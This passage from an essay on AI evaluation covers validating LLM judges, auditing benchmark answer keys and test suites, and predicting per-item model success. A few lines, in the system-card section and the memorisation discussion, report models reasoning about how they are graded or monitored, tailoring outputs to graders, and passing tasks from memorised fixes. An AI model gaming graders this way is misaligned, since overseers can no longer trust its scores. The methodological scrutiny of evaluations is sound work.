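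Agreement between the judges did not indicate accuracy. The three judges agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the official marks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven of its datasets with graded scores. Using several judges to grade a new model therefore can't replace checking one of them against something independent.

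### Why better models cost more to check

An evaluator needs incorrect outputs to estimate a grader's specificity, and a good model produces few. An expert has to label about 2,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones if 5% are wrong, and about 10,000 if 1% are wrong. Even with 100 wrong outputs, a measured specificity of 70% would have a margin of error of 9 points either way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content such as web pages. At that rate, finding 100 failures would mean checking nearly 48,000 attempts. The only practical way to check so many is with software, which can detect some kinds of failure automatically.

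The evaluator can't save many labels by checking only the outputs the grader accepted, even though all the mistakes it missed are among them. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, and the grader accepts 95% of correct outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). About 1 in 61 accepted outputs is then wrong, so finding 30 missed mistakes takes roughly 1,800 labels.

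Another common approach is to check a modest sample and report that the grader made no errors. The rule of three shows how little this can establish. If a grader makes no errors on n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. This follows from asking how high the error rate could be before an error-free sample became unlikely:

(1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.05

For 150 outputs, the answer is just under 2%.

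A grader with a 2% error rate could be missing 40% of a model's mistakes if only 5% of the model's outputs are wrong and all of the grader's errors are wrong acceptances. A sample of 150 outputs from that model would contain about eight wrong ones, and a grader that caught all eight could still have a specificity as low as 69%. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a grader that accepts everything has a 22% chance of making no errors on a sample of 150 outputs.

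Experts can estimate a model's average score without a grader by labeling a random sample of its outputs. If the model is right 95% of the time, 200 labels are enough to estimate its score to within about 3 points. Researchers need a precise estimate of the grader's specificity to reuse the grader on other models, to rely on its grades for single outputs, or to tell whether a model's error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%.

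The labels also take more effort to produce as models take on harder work. Five outside experts spent weeks on a single output, OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

### What can replace ordinary expert labels

Experts with more time, tools and an AI assistant come closest to giving ideal labels, but they are expensive, so samples stay small. Evaluators also tend to use them only for outputs that are important or possible to settle, which may not resemble the rest. The assistant may share the candidate's mistakes, and people readily accept a plausible verdict, as the annotators for BusinessCaseBench did once they had seen the automated scores. It helps if experts record their own verdict before they see the assistant's, and if the assistant comes from a different developer than the candidate and the grader.

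If a new model produces too few wrong outputs to test a grader, an evaluator can plant errors in its good ones. Planting 100 mistakes in 100 good outputs keeps the model's length and style, and avoids labelling 2,000 outputs to find natural mistakes. Planted errors are more useful for rejecting a grader than for approving it. A grader that misses obvious planted errors is inadequate, but one that catches them all may still miss the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot.

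Items with computable answers are easy to label in any number. The evaluator hides the answer from the judge, as Fiedler did, and compares the judge's verdicts with the key. Repeating this for every new model takes almost no effort, and it is probably the best early warning of a change in error rates. But it tests the judge on questions with short, definite answers, and judges are mostly used on questions without them. Even a related subject can be a poor substitute for the one being graded. When Gemma 4 31B judged Gemma 3, its J was 0.64 on mathematics, 0.39 on law, 0.37 on engineering and 0.18 on biology.

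Real outcomes can settle questions that experts can't, such as whether a forecast comes true or a software fix holds up. But they arrive late, often after a newer model has replaced the one under test, and they partly reflect luck. They also cover only outputs that somebody used. If a company uses only the outputs its grader accepts, it will learn how many of those fail but not how many good ones the grader rejected. Every correct output with a known outcome will be one the grader accepted, so the grader's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

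These substitutes have different weaknesses, so they are worth combining. If a judge does well on computable items and planted errors from the new model, experts can then carefully label a small random sample of the outputs that matter to test whether the judge also does well on those.

### What developers disclose

The public often first sees a new model's scores in the developer's system card, the document that describes the model's testing at release. Recent cards include several useful details about their graders.

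OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The card lists earlier models' scores beside Astra's. This is better than copying numbers from old cards, but even an identical grader may have different error rates on two models. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and, according to its public change log, corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because of a misconfiguration.

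The same card reports how often Astra reasons in writing about how it will be graded or monitored. This matters for validation because a model that tailors its outputs to a grader may make mistakes that the grader is unusually bad at catching, and the grader's error rates on earlier models wouldn't reflect that.

Anthropic published the full grader prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of web-style research, in the appendix of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. This lets other people run the grader on their own labelled outputs.

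Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on possible blind spots in its automated behavioural audit and on the reliability of its alignment assessment. It also reports a test in which the model runs an influence campaign on simulated people. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and its targets were simulated. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on its influence-campaign test. This ranking is valid only if the simulated people respond to all three models as real people would, or at least if their responses are unrealistic to the same degree for each.

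Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on the behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and states that the company's alignment testing still has limits. Using many scenarios doesn't reduce any bias in how the audit grades this model.

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to assess how much the model could speed up AI research (METR, 2026). METR states in its summary that it did not assess the model's alignment properties, so its testing can't serve as a check on the behavioural audit.

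These disclosures help readers judge whether a grader plausibly works. To correct a score or compare two models, readers also need the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the new model's outputs, and the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs used to estimate them. Publishing these four numbers would take one table row per important grader.

### A checklist for a particular model

"Established" here means we know a grader's error rates on a given model well enough for the intended use, even if those rates are high. The cut-offs in the table are judgement calls, and the worst row determines the overall result.

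| | Established | Partly established | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | Random sample of this model's outputs on this benchmark | Mostly other models' outputs, with a small sample of this one's | Only other models' outputs |
| Source of labels | Blind experts, or computed answers to the benchmark's own items | Planted errors, separate computable items, or experts who saw the grader's verdict first | Agreement with other judges |
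| Incorrect outputs in the sample | 100 or more | 10 to 99 | Fewer than 10, or unreported |
| Grader version | Same model, prompt and settings as in the check | Same name and prompt, but the provider may have updated the model | Changed and not rechecked |
| Comparison with another model | Error rates measured on both, precisely enough for the claimed gap | Measured on both, but precise enough only for large gaps | Assumed to be equal |

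The row on incorrect outputs matters most when someone relies on individual verdicts, for example to decide whether a model has solved a particular problem. To estimate an average score, PPI++ with a random sample of the new model's outputs is enough.

Legal Research Bench shows how the checklist works. Its error rates for GPT-5.4 as a judge are averages over all 45 answers that the attorneys marked, so they partly establish that the judge works on any one of the models that wrote those answers. They don't establish that it works on a model released next month, which would require someone to label a sample of that model's answers.

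## Auditing answer keys and test suites

Fiedler could check judges without hiring experts because an answer key supplied the reference labels. But answer keys and test suites are graders too, with their own sensitivity and specificity. Their mistakes are easier to fix than a judge's because each belongs to a particular item. Rerunning the benchmark won't reveal a wrong key, but a corrected key stays correct for every later model.

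Most of the defects that auditors find make the grader reject correct work, but some make it accept incomplete work:

| Defect | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated key | Rejects correct answers, and accepts answers that repeat the key's mistake |
| Several good answers, only one of them in the key | Rejects correct answers |
| Tests that demand an unstated detail, such as a function's name | Rejects correct code |
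| Tests for features that the task description leaves out | Rejects correct code |
| Task description that contradicts the tests | Rejects code that follows the description |
| Tests that check only part of the task | Accepts incomplete code |

An audit that examines only failed outputs can make a score less accurate, because it finds correct work that the grader rejected but misses incomplete work that it accepted. Suppose a model has a true score of 80% on 1,000 items, and the grader wrongly rejects 50 of its outputs and wrongly accepts 50 others. The errors cancel, so the raw score is also 80%. Fixing only the wrong rejections raises it to 85%.

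### How an audit works

A thorough audit has four steps:

1. Run several strong models on the whole benchmark. Collect the items they all fail, the items on which they agree with each other against the key, and a random sample of the items they pass.
2. Have AI agents investigate each item by redoing the calculation, looking up sources, or running the tests and reading the surrounding code.
3. Give the items to experts in random order. The experts record their own verdict before they see the models' answers or the agents' findings.
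4. Correct an item if the experts can establish what the right answer or a fair test would be, and remove it if they can't. Then rescore every model.

The items that strong models fail are a good place to look for wrong keys, because strong models fail few items with correct keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model always fails those items. If it gets 90% of the other 970 right, it fails 97 of them, so 24% of its failures come from wrong keys. If it gets 99% right, it fails about 10 of them, and the share rises to 76%.

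The same arithmetic applies to hard benchmarks built by keeping only questions that models fail, since this also selects for wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was built this way. FutureHouse, a company that builds agents for searching the scientific literature, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark.

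*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, has one of the better audit designs. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions in random order without knowing how any model had answered. It chose its own answer to each question before rating the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then looked at every question Opus had flagged.

| Questions | Audited | Flags upheld | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer as good | Ambiguous or flawed |
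|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a control group of 60 questions that every model solved. Opus flagged none of them, so it was not simply flagging every question it saw. But by the rule of three, zero flags in 60 questions is still compatible with defects in up to about 5% of the questions that every model solved.

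Only 25 of the 125 defective questions had a wrong or outdated key. The rest had more than one reasonable answer or some other flaw in the question, so replacing the key wouldn't fix them. Removing all 125 raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart.

The second reviewer rejected only 11 of Opus's 136 flags. The flags may have been good, but telling a reviewer to take the other side may also be a weak test. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of language models answering medical questions, telling the models to play devil's advocate reversed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answers reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. An auditor would probably do better to give the reviewer evidence for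 the key than to tell it to defend the key.

### Answer keys in mathematics and general knowledge

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published an audit of MMLU that tested a simple way to find wrong answer keys (summarised in EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). Twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

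The key was wrong on 63 of the 69 questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

One question was about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

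When all twelve models contradict an MMLU key, the key is nearly always wrong. But looking for unanimous contradictions misses most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those (40%).

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many wrong keys are left. Of the 63 wrong keys, 29 were new, meaning that MMLU-Redux hadn't corrected them. If the models detect 40% of such keys, there are about 73 in all, and 44 are still undetected. That would bring the total to about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number could well be higher, since mistakes that the reviewers missed may also be harder for the models to detect.

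A far larger share of FrontierMath's problems had errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The candidate submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula. Tiers 1–3 contain most of the problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest.

Early human checks of FrontierMath suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had checked the flags.

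The final count, released on 12 June, was 147 problems corrected or removed out of the original 350 (42%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose under the new key and the rankings stayed similar, as we'd expect if the old key mostly rejected correct answers. The answers are so complicated that a wrong answer would rarely match an error in the key by chance, so the old key's specificity was close to 1. If the errors were spread evenly, its sensitivity was about 0.58 for every model, which would explain why the rankings changed little.

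Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13%) on the old version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* page now lists a score of 20% on the corrected version. Nineteen of the 50 Tier 4 problems had errors, so a model with a true score of 20% should have scored about 12% (0.62 × 20%) with the old key. The reported 13% is very close to this, but partly by luck, since the rise amounts to only about two problems, and two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the old version each solved six problems but not the same six.

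Digital Applied reports a much larger rise for GPT-5.5, from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of it to the corrections. That attribution is hard to believe. A score of 35% is 17 problems out of 48. For the new key alone to raise the score above 70% on the corrected version, the model would have to solve those 17 again and all 12 of the corrected problems. More likely, the two runs also differed in other ways. Digital Applied notes that the figures come from different times and partly from secondary sources.

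### Tests that reject correct code

In 2024, before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. For its 2026 audit of the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a second team rechecked any problem that an engineer had flagged.

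In 49 of the 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty, the tests required a detail that the description didn't state, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems comes from a change to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of the bugs but the tests cover all three, so a solution that correctly fixes the described bug and nothing else fails.

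The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, and those 82 were 59.4% of them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. The audit wasn't designed to find tests that were too easy, because those would mostly be among the problems that o3 solved.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These then went through two separate reviews:

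- Agents ran the tests, inspected the code and looked at how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- Five experienced engineers looked at each task. They formed their own judgement from the description, the tests and the original human fix before using the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

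OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

The two reviews aren't fully independent, because both covered only the 286 flagged tasks. If the filter missed defects in the other 445, the reviewers could not have found them. OpenAI also doesn't describe a control group, so we don't know how often five engineers looking for faults would call an ordinary task broken. Having the reviewers also check 50 unflagged tasks would have helped with both problems.

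### Tests that accept unfinished code

A passing test suite shows that code behaves correctly on what the tests check, but software maintainers want more than this. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) METR had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

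The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have merged only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them years earlier. Standards may have changed, or maintainers may be inconsistent, so METR divided the models' results by this 68% baseline.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as graders than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the passing changes.

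Dividing by 68% is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have rejected. If they sometimes do, the models did worse than the adjusted figures suggest. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A baseline of 54% would put the acceptable share of the passing changes at 70%, and a baseline of 80% would put it at 47%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

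Only some of these rejections reveal errors in the test suite. Some changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and the tests should ideally have caught those. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Only the first group counts as grader error if the aim is to measure whether models can fix bugs, but both count if the aim is to measure how much work a maintainer would save. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the code, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on the models' ability.

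METR also checked whether the tests rejected correct changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one bug. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of 82 faulty problems, but several things could explain the difference. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. A faulty test can also reject code that was wrong anyway, and METR's maintainers applied a stricter standard than "fixes the bug". The sample was also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

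### Is the ceiling hard?

Broken tasks make up 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, but they have not capped scores at 70%. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed and 144 failed. Even if every one of the 144 failures was on a broken task, the model must have passed the remaining broken ones:

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
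| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest possible score if broken tasks were impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |

At OpenAI's overall estimate of 30%, about 219 tasks are broken, and the model must have passed at least 75 of them, just over a third. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. On the engineers' count, if it failed 5% of the sound tasks, it passed over half of the broken ones.

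Weak tests explain part of this, because tests that check too little make a broken task easier to pass than it should be. But by the engineers' count, weak tests are the main fault in only about 69 of the 249 tasks. The other 180 have a different main fault, and since the model failed only 144 tasks, it must have passed at least 36 of those 180. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 26.

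The model may have guessed the missing requirements on some of these. A test that requires a particular function name rejects many correct programs but accepts correct ones that use that name. A model that has read the surrounding code may choose that name because it fits the project's conventions. "Broken" here means that a pass or a failure is poor evidence about the model's ability, not that passing is impossible.

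The other explanation is that models remember the tasks or their fixes from training. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes from memory. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to pass a problem if they had seen it in training.

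It is unclear how much memory matters on SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, it had found only a few, milder cases of memorization, and no model could recite a complete fix. Later models may have seen more. Writing similar tasks based on code published after a model's training ended could help separate guessing from remembering. A model that guesses well should still pass them, but one that relies on memory should do much worse.

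Another check is to compare scores on published and unpublished items. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those it didn't. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access helped.

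FrontierMath's errors also probably set a nearly hard ceiling on scores, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key when that answer is a twelve-digit number. The same model scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 before the corrections, when about 57% of those problems were free of errors, and 38% on Tier 4, where 62% were. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%, which would have been almost impossible with the old key.

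Scores on SWE-bench Verified may still have room to rise. The highest score listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page is 83%, just under the 83.6% that would be the maximum if 82 problems were impossible. But if those 82 include the 31 almost impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved, the maximum is at least 89.8%, and the match with 83.6% is a coincidence.

Defects that only some models can get around distort comparisons more than defects that block every model. FrontierMath's errors lowered all the scores but barely changed the rankings. On a coding benchmark, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a defective task that an equally capable model that hasn't memorized it would fail. The test suite's sensitivity then differs between the two models, and the one that memorized the fix may score higher.

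### When the models help correct the key

These audits would have been much harder a few years ago, when people had to do more of the checking by hand. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. At that rate, reviewing SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks once would take about 2,200 hours. AI agents can run the tests and read the code for every task, and on FrontierMath the AI-assisted review found many errors that earlier human checks had missed.

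If models find the suspect items, argue against the existing answers and supply the replacements, the new key may record what models tend to believe. If that belief is wrong, every model that shares it will get credit for the mistake. A later model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, and its answer will look like an outlier, so it is unlikely to prompt another check of the key.

How dangerous this is depends on the benchmark. The key was wrong in at least 91% of the MMLU disputes, so siding with the models there would have done little harm. On MedXpertQA, a set of very difficult medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* found that eight candidate answers all agreed on 29% of the questions, and that 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. An auditor who always sided with the unanimous answer would change the key on 23% of the benchmark. Some of those key entries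 may be wrong, but probably nowhere near all of them.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer key is wrong if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. Three models unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of the questions (counting some where only two gave a usable answer). But when any two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% if their mistakes had been unrelated. The study therefore treats these questions only as candidates for review.

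*From Small to Large* gives some idea of how many such candidates are confirmed on review. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The audit upheld a complaint about 59 of these questions, but the reviewer's answer matched the models' on only 45. Automatically replacing the key with the models' answer would have contradicted the reviewer on about half of the 94 questions.

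The best protection is to have someone work out the answer without seeing the models' answers. For mathematics, they could do a second calculation by a different method, and for medicine, they could consult a current guideline.

Removing a doubtful item avoids putting a wrong answer into the key, but it can make the benchmark easier, because auditors mostly look for defects among the hardest items. If they remove a hard question that was sound, every model that failed it scores higher. Correcting items, as Epoch AI did with 135 of its 147 faulty problems, keeps more of the difficulty. Publishing scores on both the old and new versions lets readers see how much of a rise in scores came from the audit.

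## Measuring how predictable a model is

Even with a perfect answer key, an average score is little help in predicting which items a model will get right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a popular set of competition mathematics problems, but that figure doesn't help anyone estimate its chances on a single very easy or very hard problem, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

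Predictability is how well someone can forecast, before a model answers, whether it will succeed on a particular item. It matters most when people can give some tasks to the model and keep the rest. *PredictaBoard* uses the example of two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but at random. The first system is safer because the driver can take over after dark, while the driver of the second never knows when to take over.

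A predictable model also isn't the same thing as one that gives the same answer every time. Here are three invented models, each with a score of 50%:

| Model | Results | Same result when repeated? | Predictable from the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right on every arithmetic question, wrong on every history question | Yes | Yes |
| B | Right on half of the questions, with no visible pattern | Yes | No |
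| C | A 50% chance of success on every attempt | No | No |

Someone who has seen model B attempt a question can predict its next attempt at that question, but is no better at predicting its attempts at new questions. For model C, even predictions about the same question are no better than a coin toss.

### Training and scoring a success predictor

A success predictor learns from graded results, usually like this:

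1. Run the candidate on a large set of items and grade its outputs.
2. Convert the text of each question into numbers, for example with an embedding, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
3. On part of the items, fit a simple statistical model that turns those numbers into a probability of success.
4. On the remaining items, compare the forecasts with the grader's verdicts.

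Suppose the candidate gets 750 of 1,000 held-out questions right. The predictor gives 500 of the questions a 95% chance of success, and the candidate gets 475 of them right. It gives the other 500 a 55% chance, and the candidate gets 275 right. The last column shows what a predictor would achieve by forecasting 75% for every question.

| Measure | Meaning | This predictor | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
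| Accuracy | Share of yes-or-no forecasts that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Ranking (AUROC) | Chance that a random success had a higher forecast than a random failure, counting ties as half | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 or 0); lower is better | 0.148 | 0.188 |
| Error rate after rejecting half | Share of wrong answers among the questions kept | 5% | 25% |

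Accuracy does not reflect any of the predictor's skill. Both of its forecasts are above 50%, so both count as "yes" when converted to yes-or-no forecasts. But a company could use the forecasts to cut the model's error rate from 25% to 5% by sending the half of the questions with the lower forecast to a person.

The Brier score depends heavily on the candidate's average score, so it is hard to use for comparing candidates. *PredictaBoard* therefore also reports Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that perfect forecasts get 1 and always forecasting the candidate's average gets 0.

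### Forecasts from the question alone

In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried to avoid retraining the predictor for every new model. They trained one general predictor on the results of many earlier models. It forecasts a new model's result on a question from the question's text and the model's results on a small reference set.

They used published results for 30 models, and also ran OpenAI's models up to early 2024 on 22 reasoning datasets. The success labels were simple right-or-wrong verdicts against stored answers, from rules such as an exact match or a check that the stored answer appears somewhere in the output. (The second kind of rule can accept "14" when the answer is "4".)

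On questions like those in its training data, the general predictor did about as well as predictors trained on a full set of results for one model. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods Pacchiardi and colleagues tried. All the predictors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, which they took as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict.

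*PredictaBoard*, from a larger team that included Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo, turned the problem into a benchmark. It pairs each of 41 language models with 12 predictors, which combine four ways of turning a question into numbers with three kinds of statistical model, for a total of 492 pairs. The team trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, then tested them on the rest of it and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks not used in training.

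The team used existing labels instead of grading anything itself. It took the labels for 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and those for three versions of GPT-4o from MMLU-Pro's repository.

Most pairs did only slightly better or worse than a predictor with no skill. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. Scores were lower on the unfamiliar tasks, and the pairs that did best there were not the best on MMLU-Pro.

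The benchmark's main measure is the share of questions a predictor can accept while keeping the candidate's error rate below 5%, 10% or 20%. In the invented example above, the share is 50% at a 5% limit. Several real pairs did well at the 20% limit, but the share fell sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every predictor.

This measure combines the candidate's ability with the predictor's skill. The designers wanted that because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. However, a model that is right 96% of the time meets the 5% limit on every question without a predictor, so a better result doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more predictable.

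Zhou and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 18 rubrics they wrote, which people can interpret. Each rubric rates a question from 0 to 5 or more on one source of difficulty, such as the need for a particular ability or field of knowledge. A puzzle about where a character mistakenly thinks her marble is might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

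Each candidate gets an ability level on each of the same scales, estimated from its graded answers. If its levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the candidate will probably fail because its level on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. In practice, a predictor trained on the ratings works better than this comparison.

Across 15 models, predictors based on the ratings beat those based on embeddings and fine-tuned language models. The advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where the 2024 study had found little predictability. At least some of the unpredictability in that study was therefore due to weak predictors.

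The success labels in this study came from grading the 15 models' answers. Some of the questions are open-ended, so their answers can't be graded by matching a letter. The language model that rated the questions supplied only the predictor's inputs. If an evaluator used the same model to rate the questions and grade the answers, its errors in interpreting a question could affect the forecast and the label in the same way, making the predictor look better than it was.

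### Models that forecast their own grades

A model can also predict its own success. In *RPRA* (2026), Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues asked 11 open models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The aim is to let a small model on a phone answer the questions it can and pass the rest to a larger one. The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and MMLU-Pro's exam subjects.

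Without further help, the smaller models usually did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Models that reason before answering often did better. When Ashley and colleagues gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each dataset, forecast accuracy improved by up to 55% on average across the datasets. Training small models on their own past grades improved accuracy by up to 52%.

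These gains don't necessarily mean that the models learned which individual questions they could answer. A model with "bad" grades on 90% of the mathematics problems can forecast "bad" for all of them and be right 90% of the time. To do this, it only has to recognise a mathematics problem and read its report card. Such forecasts may be enough to decide which questions to pass on, but their AUROC within the mathematics dataset would be 0.5. Reporting AUROC separately for each dataset would show how much more the models had learned.

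Llama 3.3 70B produced all the labels, using the dataset's own answers where there were any. It graded all 11 models' answers to a question together, because grading them separately had shown less difference between the models. An answer's grade could therefore depend on what the other ten models had written. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the 11 candidates, so for that model the task was to forecast the grade it gave its own answer.

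Ashley and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. They found that its grades varied more between candidates than between subjects, and took this as evidence that its grading wasn't very random. They also repeated the experiment with a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and got similar results. Neither check would detect a mistake that both judges make regularly. On the programming dataset, report cards and training often failed to help, and Ashley and colleagues suspect the judge wasn't good enough to grade the code.

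### Three explanations for a poor result

Each of these studies measured a pair, consisting of a candidate and a predictor. *PredictaBoard* shows this most directly with the version of GPT-4o that scored highest on MMLU-Pro. Its error rate after rejecting a given share of questions varied substantially from one predictor to another, although its answers were exactly the same. A good result (with sound labels) shows that a model is at least that predictable. A poor one has three possible explanations, and an evaluator can test each of them:

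| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The predictor is weak | Try a better predictor on the same labels |
| The candidate's success depends on chance | Run the candidate on the same items again |
| The labels contain grading errors | Have experts relabel a random sample |

The first test can only ever succeed, since failing to find a better predictor doesn't prove that none exists.

Chance limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every item. The most accurate yes-or-no forecast is to predict success every time, which is right 90% of the time. The best possible Brier score comes from always forecasting 0.9. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is then 0.01 for successes and 0.81 for failures, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

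The AUROC for this candidate can't exceed 0.5 except by luck, because no item is riskier than any other. By that measure the candidate is completely unpredictable, yet its Brier score of 0.09 is much better than the 0.148 in the earlier example. A comparison of two models therefore needs to include both AUROC and Brier score.

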